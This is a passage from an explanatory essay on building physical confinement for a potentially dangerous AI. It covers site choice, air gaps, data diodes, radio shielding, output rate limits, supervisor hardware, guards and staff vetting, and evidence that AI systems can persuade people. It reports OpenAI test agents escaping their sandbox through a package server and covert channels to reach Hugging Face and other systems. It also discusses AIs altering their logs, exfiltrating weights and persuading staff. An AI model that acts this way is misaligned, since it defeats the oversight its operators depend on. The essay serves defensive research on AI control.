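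A facility with sixteen GPUs would need few repairs. During 54 days of Llama 3.1 training, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed 220 of them to faulty GPUs or their memory. At the same rate per GPU, sixteen GPUs would have about three such faults in two years. The operators could keep a complete second set in a storeroom. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The operators could inspect every spare part before the AI arrived and then accept very few deliveries.

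Operators cannot keep a spare gigawatt data centre. The security head of a commercial site told Harris and Harris that recovery from a strike on one key component would take six months to a year, and many such parts are on back-order for several years. The strike might cost an attacker $20,000 to $30,000, while the facility is worth $2 billion. At a remote site, attackers could also target the only road or power line outside the fence. Such attacks matter less for a confinement facility, because the AI stops running when it loses power.

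The small site has a serious limitation because the model must first be trained elsewhere. If a model can become dangerous during training, confinement begins too late, and someone still has to move the weights to the site. A government that wanted containment from the first day of training would have to accept the gigawatt site with all its pipes and cables, or train much smaller models.

### Islands, deserts, bases, laboratories and caves

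The water around an island is a natural barrier, but workers, spare parts and fuel must cross it too. Developers proposing a large commercial data centre at Kangerlussuaq in Greenland also have to plan for energy production and a subsea data cable, according to *Plans advance for large AI data center in Greenland*. A confinement operator would leave out the cable but would still need the power.

Deserts offer empty land and long views, and some desert sites are already guarded. The Nevada National Security Site, the former nuclear test site, is larger than Rhode Island and contains a laboratory for plutonium experiments nearly 300 metres underground. Las Vegas is about 100 kilometres away, so staff can live in a city and commute. Military bases elsewhere also have fences and controlled airspace, but an enemy will have listed them as targets, and their commanders have other duties.

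National laboratories can also provide scientists with security clearances and experience of classified computing. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The purpose was research rather than confinement, but the plan showed that a developer was willing to run a leading model on a government machine. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres and new power plants, including the Oak Ridge and Savannah River nuclear reservations.

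Caves and mines protect against bombs and block most radio signals, but they lose heat slowly because rock conducts it poorly. In London, a century of trains has warmed the clay around some Underground tunnels by several degrees. The Lefdal data centre in Norway, in a former mine, uses cold water from a fjord for cooling. Two servers would not need this, since an ordinary ventilation shaft can remove the 28 kilowatts of heat they produce.

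Recruitment may decide the choice of site. Harris and Harris concede that researchers used to San Francisco may refuse to move to a remote place and live under surveillance, but suspect that many of the best would come because they regard the work as a calling. Los Alamos partly supports this view, since the US Army persuaded leading physicists to move to an isolated mesa there in 1943, but the war helped it recruit them. A confinement facility would need good people for decades, including guards and technicians who feel no such calling. For a building that only runs finished models, a guarded reserve within commuting distance of a town therefore looks better than a remote island.

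### The Island and later plans

The best-known proposal for a secluded site is named after an island. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies who soon afterwards became head of the British government's AI taskforce, described it in a Financial Times essay of April 2023, also online at Today in the Markets as *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Under his proposal, experts would have to build "God-like AI", his term for superintelligence, inside a highly secure, air-gapped enclosure, and trying to build it anywhere else would be illegal. Companies could sell such a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe.

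Hogarth calls his proposed enclosure a thought experiment, and it concerns law more than location. He doesn't say where the enclosure would stand or how it would get its power, although he wants people to build new systems there, which would make it a training site. He cites Cern, the European particle-physics laboratory, as a precedent for governments removing the profit motive from research. Cern is a weak precedent for confinement, because it is on the edge of Geneva and shares its results with the world.

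*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would have the world's only permitted facility for advanced AI. The facility would be in a neutral and secure place, with guards, biometric locks and no connection between its sensitive systems and outside networks. The paper gives Singapore as an example because of its technical expertise, stable politics and good relations with both the United States and China. However, Singapore is a poor physical site because it is hot, crowded and short of land.

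Hausenloy and colleagues also think it unnecessary to move all the researchers to one site, since much of the work can happen remotely. This is hard to reconcile with the air gap. Researchers abroad could write theory or test small models, but anyone who worked directly with the confined system from another country would need a data connection to it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative and admit that this would make security harder.

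More recent plans spread the machines over many sites and rely on inspection. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty under which nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. The small Llama 3.1 site described above also has sixteen, so a confinement facility of the minimum size would be just within the limit and would not be inspected. A treaty on dangerous systems would need to cover such sites separately.

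In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under its "Plan A", all AI chips would go to secure data centres that the United States and China could both audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If the deal collapsed, a government could use kill switches to destroy computing capacity that its rival had built since the deal began, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Foreign inspectors would have to reach the data centres quickly and often, so an extremely remote site would make their work harder.

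### From Plum Island to Kansas

The United States has already debated whether good engineering can make an island site unnecessary. From the 1950s, its government confined research on live foot-and-mouth virus to Plum Island, a short ferry ride from Long Island, New York. In 1978 the virus escaped the laboratory and infected animals in outdoor pens on the island, but it did not reach the mainland.

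By the 2000s the laboratory was old, and the Department of Homeland Security wanted to replace it. The department judged candidate sites on nearby research, available workers, the practicalities of building and running the laboratory, and local support. None of these criteria concerned distance from livestock. The department chose Manhattan, Kansas, next to a university with a veterinary school, in a state with about twice as many cattle as people. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected that the department lacked evidence that the work would be as safe on the mainland. An earlier study had examined the easier question of whether a mainland laboratory was technically feasible.

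Congress then made the department assess the risk at the Kansas site and asked the National Research Council, part of the US national academies, to review the result. The 2010 assessment implied an almost 70% chance that virus would escape and infect animals outside during the laboratory's 50-year life. An outbreak would cost $9 billion to $50 billion. The expected loss was therefore roughly $6 billion to $35 billion, several times the building's eventual price of $1.25 billion. The reviewers thought the real risks and costs could be higher.

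The department changed the design and repeated the analysis. In 2012 it estimated the chance of an outbreak over 50 years at 0.11%. The yearly odds had fallen from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 45,000. If an outbreak would still cost the same, the expected loss over the 50 years fell to between $10 million and $55 million.

The reviewers considered the new design sound and the new analysis an improvement, but they did not believe the resulting risk estimate. They found the estimates of human error too optimistic and poorly supported, and thought the department had underestimated how much infectious material could escape. They also found that the department had mishandled the links between failures and so treated some safeguards as more independent than they were. The department built the laboratory anyway. The Department of Agriculture later took it over and formally opened it in May 2023.

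Better filters and procedures probably made the Kansas laboratory safer, though hardly a thousand times safer in two years. An AI developer who wanted to trade a remote site for better engineering would have to produce the same kind of estimate with much less evidence, since nobody has a record of how often AI confinement fails. However, the developer would lose less protection by giving up the remote site. Plum Island's isolation was valuable because the virus needed animals to infect and few were within reach, whereas an AI that got onto a network could find usable computers everywhere.

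## Cutting the building off from networks, radio and shared power

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet from a test environment designed to keep them off it. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which stores AI models and data for other developers.

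*OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident* (Borah, 2026) describes an environment with a single deliberate opening, an internal server that kept copies of open-source software packages. Such a server normally fetches its packages from the internet, so a model with access to it is one machine away from the outside world. The models also exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and communicated through unauthorised channels.

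A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and the staff on call traced the alarm to agents that were moving through the network using an improvised message board. The staff decided to let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also reached other outside systems, including those of a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs and a user's account at another, unnamed service.

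OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* promises tighter network and access controls across the company's research, more confined execution, regular automated security tests and closer monitoring. It also concludes that the guardrails around OpenAI's public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. If so, those products had better safeguards, at least in this respect, than the company's experiment in computer break-ins.

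These changes appear to harden the research network but leave it connected. A test of this kind could probably run without any connection, though. The operators would copy the packages onto a disk, check it, carry it into a building with no outside network and run the models there. The test would stall whenever a model needed a package that wasn't on the disk, but adding one is seldom urgent.

### RAND's security levels

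A 2024 study by Nevo and colleagues, published by the US research organisation RAND, sorts protections for model weights into five security levels (SL), each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. The researchers interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
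| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | All copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Dedicated devices for the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

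In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. The specialists disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses. Eight layers also add little protection unless they fail independently.

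Others have since tried to turn SL5 into a plan. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, started work in March 2025. It has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

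In March 2026 the group published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The imagined attacker has the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The group began with buildings and chips because these take years to design and companies can't add them quickly.

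Thiergart and colleagues regard an AI that tries to escape or sabotage research as a kind of disloyal insider. They think defences against spies will also stop much of what such an AI might do, but their draft contains no measures specifically for it. The draft is still the most detailed public description of an isolated AI facility, and a designer can adapt it for buildings where the AI is more dangerous than the people who enter.

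### Air gaps and one-way links

The SL5 network is air-gapped, but encrypted lines may connect it across several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

Encrypting the line between two sites keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, but it does not stop an AI on the network from using the line to reach the other site. A confinement facility should therefore keep the air gap around one building. It also needs to remove connections that are easy to forget, such as the wireless chips in many ordinary devices and the separate network port on the small management computer inside most servers. The SL5 draft requires staff to remove or disable every wireless component and allows no cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment in the protected area. An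 AI facility would have to make an exception for its security cameras and wire them to a separate system.

Attackers have crossed air gaps. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) warns that developers may also create unintended connections while working around a technical problem. It adds that an air gap does not protect the test records or the hardware from the AI. If an AI can alter its own logs, researchers may declare it safe and move it somewhere less secure.

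Some data still has to pass in and out. A one-way link, or data diode, usually has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other. Nothing at the receiving end can transmit, so no software fault can reverse the flow. The receiver also can't confirm that data has arrived. Ordinary internet traffic depends on such confirmations, so the operators need special software at both ends. The sender usually repeats the data or adds extra bits so that the receiver can repair errors.

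Operators of secret networks typically use one-way links to bring data in without letting secrets out. Nuclear plants use them in the opposite direction, to send readings to office computers without giving an attacker a way in. An AI facility needs to receive documents and software and to send out answers. But two one-way links in opposite directions make a two-way connection if they meet at the same outside computer. The outgoing link should therefore end at a machine with no path back to the incoming one, and a person or a separate checking system should decide what leaves that machine.

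### Disks and other media

A disc is simpler than a one-way link for occasional deliveries, and the operators can fit the machine inside the building with a drive that reads discs but cannot write to them. Under the SL5 draft, all outside data first goes to a staging area that has no physical connection to the internal systems. Automatic scanners examine it there, and human reviewers check whatever the scanners flag. Only data that passes this screening moves on.

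The scanners look for ordinary malicious code and for material that could manipulate an AI model, such as poisoned training data or text with hidden instructions. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect such material when a skilled attacker has prepared it. This is a reason for a confinement facility to keep deliveries rare and to choose their contents before the AI can ask for anything. Examining a standard collection of textbooks and software once is much easier than examining a stream of files that the AI has requested.

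Disks that leave the building are even more dangerous, because a pocket-sized disk can hold the whole model. The SL5 draft allows large transfers between sites only on encrypted disks with physical safeguards. A facility that runs one finished model has little need for such transfers, so its operators could ban outgoing disks.

### What 100 decibels of shielding means

Every working computer gives off weak radio waves, and someone may also smuggle in a transmitter. The answer to both is a room lined with metal. Engineers rate such a room in decibels (dB), according to how much it weakens a signal:

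attenuation in dB = 10 × log₁₀ (power without the shield ÷ power with the shield)

Every 10 dB of shielding cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten, so a 20 dB shield lets through one hundredth of the power and a 100 dB shield lets through one ten-billionth.

This is a very large reduction, but it may not be enough by itself. If a phone inside the room transmits at one watt, 100 dB of shielding leaves a ten-billionth of a watt outside. Phones can work with signals thousands of times weaker than that, so a good receiver against the wall might still detect it. Guarded land around the building adds to the shield's protection by keeping receivers at a distance. Moving a receiver from one metre away to 100 metres cuts the power reaching it by another factor of 10,000, or 40 dB.

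A common military requirement is 100 dB. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a specification from the US Navy's construction command, sets it as the default for radio waves between 50 megahertz and 10 gigahertz. This range includes Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and most mobile-phone signals. Some 5G equipment and satellite terminals use higher frequencies, so a builder today should also have the room tested above 10 gigahertz. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through steel more easily. The default for them is only 60 dB (a factor of one million) at 14 kilohertz, rising to 100 dB at 200 kilohertz.

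An ordinary secure room for intelligence work does not meet this standard. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains that the usual US rules for such rooms often rely on distance to the edge of the site, and that the room itself is not radio-tight. A radio-tight room needs continuous metal on all six sides, including under the floor.

Openings are the weak points in a room's shielding. A shielded door has rows of springy metal fingers around its edge that press against the frame when it closes. NAVFAC calls for hinges and latches that last for 10,000 uses without any loss of shielding. A door used 50 times a day would reach that number in 200 days. The SL5 draft already requires an entrance with two interlocked doors, so if both were shielded, at least one shielded door would always be closed.

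Air enters through a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes. A radio wave cannot travel freely down a tube much narrower than half its wavelength, and at 10 gigahertz the wavelength is three centimetres. Tubes a few millimetres wide and a few centimetres long therefore let air through and block the radio waves. Installers weld or solder metal pipes to the shield all the way round, because radio waves would leak through even a small gap. Optical fibre is easier to bring in because glass does not conduct electricity, and NAVFAC accepts that fibre can pass through the shield without a filter.

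A weld that looks perfect can still leak radio signals, so inspectors pass a detector along every seam during construction. They then test the finished room with the doors closed, the fans running and the electrical filters under load. The US National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994) rates the whole room by the lowest reading from any test. It also requires the room to keep that rating for at least five years with routine maintenance.

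NAVFAC's specification covers rooms smaller than 50 square metres. Such a room could hold the two servers that can run Llama 3.1, or one rack of newer chips, with space for people to work, but not a training site with thousands of accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a shield around each rack of machines that process the weights. This seems more practical in a large hall, but it multiplies the doors, filters and vents that can fail.

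### Filtered and local power

Power cables can carry radio signals through a shielded wall, so every cable needs a filter where it enters. The NSA specification requires 100 dB of isolation on the power supply from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. NAVFAC includes neutral wires among those that need filters, which an installer might otherwise treat as harmless.

A filter has to let through the mains current, which alternates 50 or 60 times a second, so it cannot hide slow changes in how much electricity the building uses. These changes reveal something about what the computers are doing, and anyone who shares the supply may be able to measure them. Thiergart and colleagues require dedicated power conditioning, which is equipment between the supply and the computers that hides such patterns.

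A small facility can avoid the shared supply by running a diesel generator on site. It could also use two sets of batteries, one charging from the grid while the other runs the computers. The computers would then never be electrically connected to the grid, although the grid operator could still see how much energy the site took each day. Two servers that draw 28 kilowatts, including their cooling, need about 670 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly the capacity of ten electric car batteries. Neither option would be cheap for a gigawatt training site, which would have to rely on power conditioning instead.

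### Motors and machine tools

Armstrong wanted a boxed AI to have no manipulators. The simplest way to ensure this is to keep robots, 3D printers and laboratory instruments out of the building. The AI can still design parts and experiments, and people elsewhere can decide whether to build or run them. This gives reviewers time to check each design, but it rules out an automated laboratory in which an AI runs hundreds of experiments a day.

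The motors in the fans and pumps have to stay because they keep the computers cool. A temperature sensor and a simple controller that the AI cannot reach should run them. The same applies to the small fans inside the servers, because ordinary software can often change their speed.

### Separate processors for the supervisor

The walls, filters and air gap surround the whole room, so they don't separate the AI from the supervising software, which is inside with it. Programmers usually isolate an untrusted program from the rest of a computer with a sandbox or a virtual machine, both of which rely on software and shared processors. Babcock and colleagues found these tools useful but noted that researchers kept discovering new flaws in them.

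Guillotine, by Mickens and colleagues, gives the AI and its supervisor separate processor cores and memory. A core reaches memory and other components through sets of wires called buses. No bus leads from the AI's cores to the supervisor's private memory, so a software bug cannot give the AI access to it. The supervisor's cores do have a private bus to the AI's memory, which they can use while the AI's cores are halted.

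The AI's cores have no direct connection to a disk or any other device. To read a file, the AI writes a request into a small area of memory shared with the supervisor and signals a supervisor core. If the request is reasonable, that core reads the file from the disk, puts the result into the shared memory and signals back.

A hardware limit on the number of signals stops the AI from overwhelming the supervisor with requests. The supervisor can run the AI's program one instruction at a time, set alarms on particular parts of its memory and erase the traces a computation leaves in a processor. It can also lock the AI's memory so that no new machine code can run there. Mickens and colleagues want this lock to prevent the AI from improving itself, but any program the AI wrote and compiled would then have to run on another machine.

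The supervisor's software still has to read what the AI writes in the shared memory, so it must handle any request correctly. Mickens and colleagues would keep this software small and prove mathematically that it is free of certain kinds of error. Engineers have done this for a few small operating systems, at great expense.

The larger uncertainty is about the GPUs, which do most of a large model's computation. Under Guillotine, the AI's cores can reach the GPUs only through the supervisor, and Mickens and colleagues do not measure how much this would slow the model down. They also describe the separation of ordinary processors in much more detail than that of GPUs, which hold most of the weights and exchange data with each other at very high speed.

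Inside an air-gapped room, builders could leave out Guillotine's network port and keep only the ports for disks, GPUs and the console. The AI would then have to defeat the supervisor before it could look for a way out of the room.

### What a slow line protects

The system's answers have to leave the room over some line, and the speed of that line limits how much else can leave with them. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing this by the line's speed in bits per second gives the shortest time in which anyone could send out an uncompressed copy. By comparison, a page of plain text takes up about three kilobytes, or 24,000 bits.

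| Speed of the outgoing line | Two terabytes of weights | One page of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 24 millionths of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 6 months | 0.02 seconds |
| 50 kilobits per second | 10 years | Half a second |
| 1 kilobit per second | 500 years | 24 seconds |

The SL5 draft requires such a limit on every enclave, the innermost part of the network, where the weights are. The limit has to be a physical property of the equipment, because anyone who takes control of the software can change a limit set in software. A physical limit holds even if every monitor fails to notice a theft.

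RAND's specialists argued heatedly about this measure. Some called it incredibly useful and said it would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to that work. They could both be right, about different facilities. A line of 50 kilobits per second can carry about 180,000 pages of text a day, far more than a research team could read. But a service that sent a million one-page answers a day would need about 280 kilobits per second, and a thief who took over that whole line could steal the weights in under two years. A service that sent images or video would need a much faster line.

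The designer should also leave a margin for compression. Developers often store weights at a quarter of the usual precision with a modest loss of quality, which would cut a ten-year transfer to two and a half years. Even without compression, the limit protects small models poorly. Sending a ten-gigabyte model over the 50-kilobit-per-second line would take less than three weeks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the model is much larger than the output people need from it.

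Even a strict limit on outgoing data doesn't stop short messages, such as a stolen password or a page of instructions for an accomplice. It doesn't protect know-how either. RAND pointed out in 2024 that a model's design is so much smaller than its weights that an engineer can carry it out in their head. In a later study, RAND extended the security levels to such algorithmic insights, which it considers far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Competitors can also train their own model on a large enough collection of the confined model's answers.

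A slow line therefore protects the weights of a large model from theft. Someone still has to read what comes out, and a slow line makes this easier, since a reviewer can examine a few hundred pages a day but not a few hundred million. To keep the output reviewable, the operators might set the limit well below what is needed to prevent theft of the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by deleting the model's working notes (the text in which it reasons before it answers) and sending out only the result. This makes sense when the threat is a thief, but if the AI itself may be hostile, its supervisors will want to read those notes. The facility should therefore store them inside and let reviewers read them there.

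Another of their arrangements is less suited to a hostile AI. Their draft allows only tested and signed code near the weights, so experiments that the AI writes for itself run elsewhere in the isolated network, in confined environments with limited privileges. This puts the AI's own programs in the part of the network with looser rules and more connections, including the lines to other sites. A confinement facility would need a second sealed room for these experiments, with no line to anywhere else.

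### What isolation costs

Babcock and colleagues divide containment measures into light, medium and heavy, according to how much the measures hamper the people developing or using the AI. An accessible off switch is a light measure, and restricting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers is a heavy one. In 2016 they thought that light measures were enough for the research of the time and that developers were unlikely to accept heavier ones. They wrote that light measures would probably not be enough for an AI that could improve itself.

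An air gap hinders some uses of AI much more than others. Engineers who test whether a model can break into computers can bring everything they need on a disk, and their output is a report. Mathematicians could also work with an isolated model, because they can wait a day for a proof and check it without trusting the model. An AI that answers customers' questions, books flights or repairs live software is almost useless without a network connection.

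RAND's study recommended completely isolating weights except when customers were using the model, and called for more research on how to protect models in use. The SL5 draft avoids this problem because its network contains nothing the public can reach. It is meant mainly for companies whose AI does AI research internally, which Thiergart and colleagues expect to become more valuable than sales to customers. They may be right, but the companies now earn their money by selling access. A company that put its best model behind an air gap would lose that income, while its competitors could keep earning it.

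The SL5 draft forbids network connections between enclaves, which also hinders training one model across separate sites, because the machines have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that couriers could carry the updates between sites on disks once a day. Delivering a two-terabyte disk daily is equivalent to a 185-megabit-per-second line, which is slow for a data centre. They list the question as unresolved and acknowledge that the rule may make such training impossible.

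Isolation also makes work harder for the people inside. At SL5, RAND puts security so far ahead of availability that nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault. Engineers in the SL5 enclaves also have no interactive programming tools, and their code must pass tests and receive a digital signature before it can run. Under these rules, a repair that normally takes ten minutes may take days, and the engineers will be tempted to make the kind of improvised connection that Babcock and colleagues feared. The operators can reduce the temptation by stocking the building with spare equipment and a large library of software before the AI arrives, and by employing enough reviewers that the approved way of bringing in a file takes hours instead of weeks.

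## Controlling who enters and who gives orders

An air gap and a shielded room don't remove the risks of having reviewers, engineers and guards walk in and out every day. An intruder could force his way past them, and the AI could try to win one of them over. Security engineers at nuclear sites calculate whether guards will catch an intruder in time, and the same calculation shows why guards are of little use against the AI itself.

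### Detection, delay and response

In a physical protection system, sensors and the people who monitor them detect an intruder, barriers delay him, and guards respond. According to *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of slides from the US nuclear-weapons laboratory Sandia, the system succeeds if, after the first alarm, the guards can arrive before the intruder finishes his task.

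Suppose an intruder needs one minute to get from the fence to the building, three to break through the outer wall and four to open the door of the machine room. A sensor raises the alarm as he climbs the fence. An operator takes a minute to check the camera picture and call the guards, who need four more minutes to arrive. The guards therefore get there three minutes before he can open the machine room door.

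If the first alarm comes from the machine-room door instead, the intruder needs only four more minutes, and the guards arrive a minute too late. The outer wall is therefore the last place where an alarm gives the guards enough time, which Aragon calls the critical detection point. A barrier outside the first sensor adds no useful delay, because an intruder can spend any amount of time getting through it without setting off an alarm. Designers therefore place barriers behind the first sensor, a principle that the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) calls "delay after detection".

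An alarm counts as a detection only if someone checks it. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) puts this as "no assessment = no detection". The International Atomic Energy Agency calculates the chance of detection by multiplying the chance that a sensor picks up the intruder by the chance that the operator judges the alarm correctly. If both are 95%, the result is about 90%. Two such sensors, one at the fence and one at the wall, would together miss about 1% of intruders if they failed independently. The miss rate is probably higher when the same operator watches both, because a tired operator may misjudge both alarms.

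The times are uncertain too. Sandia National Laboratories' *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology* (2013) criticises the traditional method of simply adding up the time for each barrier. If the delay in the example follows a bell curve with a mean of eight minutes and a standard deviation of two, and the response follows one with a mean of five minutes and a standard deviation of one, the guards would come too late in about 9% of attacks, despite an average margin of three minutes.

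The guards must also be able to defeat the attackers once they arrive. In Sandia National Laboratories' *US Domestic Small Modular Reactor Physical Protection System Analysis* (2022), responders from outside the site prevented sabotage 78% of the time in one type of attack by six or fewer people. A remote confinement facility would be farther from outside help than most reactors, so it probably needs its own armed guards.

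Intruders choose their route, so the IAEA judges a site by the path on which guards are least likely to arrive in time to stop them. The same analysis of a confinement facility would have to include the cooling ducts and the loading bay as well as the front door.

### Why guards cannot stop the AI

A fence does not delay an AI that acts from inside. Over the 50-kilobit-per-second line described earlier, it can send out a ten-kilobyte program in less than two seconds. In the five minutes that the guards need, it can send about 600 pages of text over the same line, or more than 37 gigabytes over a gigabit line.

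Even a guard standing next to the machine would need several seconds to understand the alarm and reach for a switch, so the barriers against the AI have to be in place before it acts, or respond automatically. Guards are there to stop people, including any who might carry something out for the AI.

The operators can, however, gain time by delaying the output. If every message waits for an hour on a machine that the AI cannot reach, the staff have an hour to react to an alarm and delete the message. Turchin wants similar delays for the operators' own actions, so that they have time to reconsider. A delay helps only if something raises suspicion during it, so a message that looks harmless will still go out.

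The IAEA also warns of "blended" attacks, in which intruders break into the security computers and send false camera pictures or alarm signals to the guards. An AI with any way to reach those computers could help an intruder in the same way, so it has to be isolated from the alarm system as strictly as from the internet.

### From the fence to the console

Secure government rooms depend on detecting intruders and responding to them. Under US rules, a room where people leave top-secret papers in the open needs an alarm that guards answer within 15 minutes, or within five if the room has no layers of protection around it. Staff leave their phones outside. International recommendations for the most dangerous nuclear material include an inner area within a protected area, with few entrances and searches of people and vehicles entering and leaving. Oak Ridge National Laboratory counts entry checks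 and searches for contraband as part of detection, alongside sensors.

These layers work best against outsiders. According to the IAEA, an insider may have access to the site, authority over other people, and knowledge of how the protection works, and can wait for the best moment to act. Some insiders work elsewhere, and the IAEA gives the example of a headquarters manager who seldom visits the site but could send it a false delivery order. An AI company executive under commercial pressure might have similar authority, so nobody outside the facility should be able to order its staff to loosen the confinement.

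#### Vetting

The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives for insiders. A background check looks for signs of these before someone starts work, but people can change afterwards. The United States therefore screens staff with access to nuclear weapons or material throughout their employment, using reliability programmes that include medical and psychological assessments, drug tests and reports from supervisors. In a typical year of the 1970s and 1980s, the Department of Defense removed roughly 3% to 5% of the people in its programme from nuclear duty. At that rate, a confinement facility with 60 staff would lose two or three people a year and need trained replacements.

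Vetting is designed to find people who might want to do harm. It is much less useful against what the IAEA calls an unwitting insider, someone an adversary exploits without their knowledge. An engineer who is loyal, sober and free of debt could still install a harmful program that the AI wrote because it looks useful. Vetting also happens before staff know what the AI will offer them, and the AI could appeal to their ambition or compassion in ways that no earlier employer did.

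#### The two-person rule

Under the two-person rule, nobody enters a sensitive area or performs a sensitive task alone. In the US nuclear forces, each person must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. A guard who watches an engineer type commands does not meet that standard, so a confinement facility would need a second engineer.

Turchin mentions Edward Snowden as an example of high-security staff controls failing. Snowden copied large numbers of secret files while working as a contract system administrator at the US National Security Agency. After he gave them to journalists in 2013, the agency announced a two-person rule for its system administrators. Administrators of an AI system would have the same kind of access, and it would be far better to start with the rule than to add it after a theft.

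The two-person rule is expensive. Staffing one post around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, even before holidays and illness, so a two-person post takes at least nine. The rule also works poorly if the two people are close friends or always work together. Pairing people at random at the start of each shift would prevent a dishonest engineer from choosing a sympathetic partner.

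#### Searches

Guards at a nuclear site can search people with radiation detectors, but a memory card gives off no radiation. The largest cards now hold two terabytes, enough to store a model with a trillion weights, and weigh about a quarter of a gram. A metal detector sensitive enough to find one would also react to zips and fillings.

Searches are still worth doing because they deter careless or half-hearted people and catch larger devices. But the builder should assume that a determined employee can get a memory card in and out, and should make sure that the machines have nowhere to plug it in. Turchin would bar operators from carrying unauthorised disks or other media in or out. No search can stop staff from leaving with a short message they have memorised.

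#### Separating the jobs

An employee persuaded by the AI is most dangerous if they can also change its confinement. A facility could therefore assign different people to talk to the AI and to change its confinement.

| Job | Contact with the AI | Power over the confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner | Writes questions and reads answers | None |
| Reviewer | Reads answers before they leave | Can hold back a message |
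| Administrator | None | Votes on how strict the isolation should be |
| Technician | None | Works on the hardware, always with a second technician |
| Guard | None | Controls the doors |

This separation cannot be complete, because administrators need to know how the AI behaves before they can vote sensibly, and they learn this from people who have read its answers. A questioner who has come to trust the AI will describe it favourably. Fixed report forms would limit this influence, as would figures that the supervisor's hardware records without input from the AI, but both would leave out some of what an experienced questioner notices.

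Turchin also wants to keep the operators' personal details from the AI. New staff can avoid mentioning their families or politics, but if the model was trained on the public web, its training data may already include a good deal about any researcher who has written there. Questioners should at least work under numbers instead of names and write their questions in a standard style that hides who wrote them.

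### The evidence on persuasion

These controls assume that an AI might talk a sensible person into breaking the rules. The oldest evidence comes from five role-playing games in which Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade a gatekeeper to release it. He won three, as Armstrong reports in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval for his success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were volunteers who knew that nothing dangerous would escape. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so other researchers cannot judge what changed the gatekeepers' minds.

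Armstrong mentions only the ten-dollar reward. But Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he played the last three games for thousands of dollars and won just one. Higher stakes may have made the gatekeepers more stubborn, though with so few games the losses could easily be due to chance.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June, reports much larger experiments. They compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

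The AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Randomly chosen members of the public managed 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. After two four-hour practice sessions against the AI, the debaters reached 9.7, but the improvement could be due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the two rounds with the public and the debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

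In a further experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence. This evidence is useful because it concerns an action as well as an opinion, but giving a few pence to a respected charity is very different from releasing a dangerous AI.

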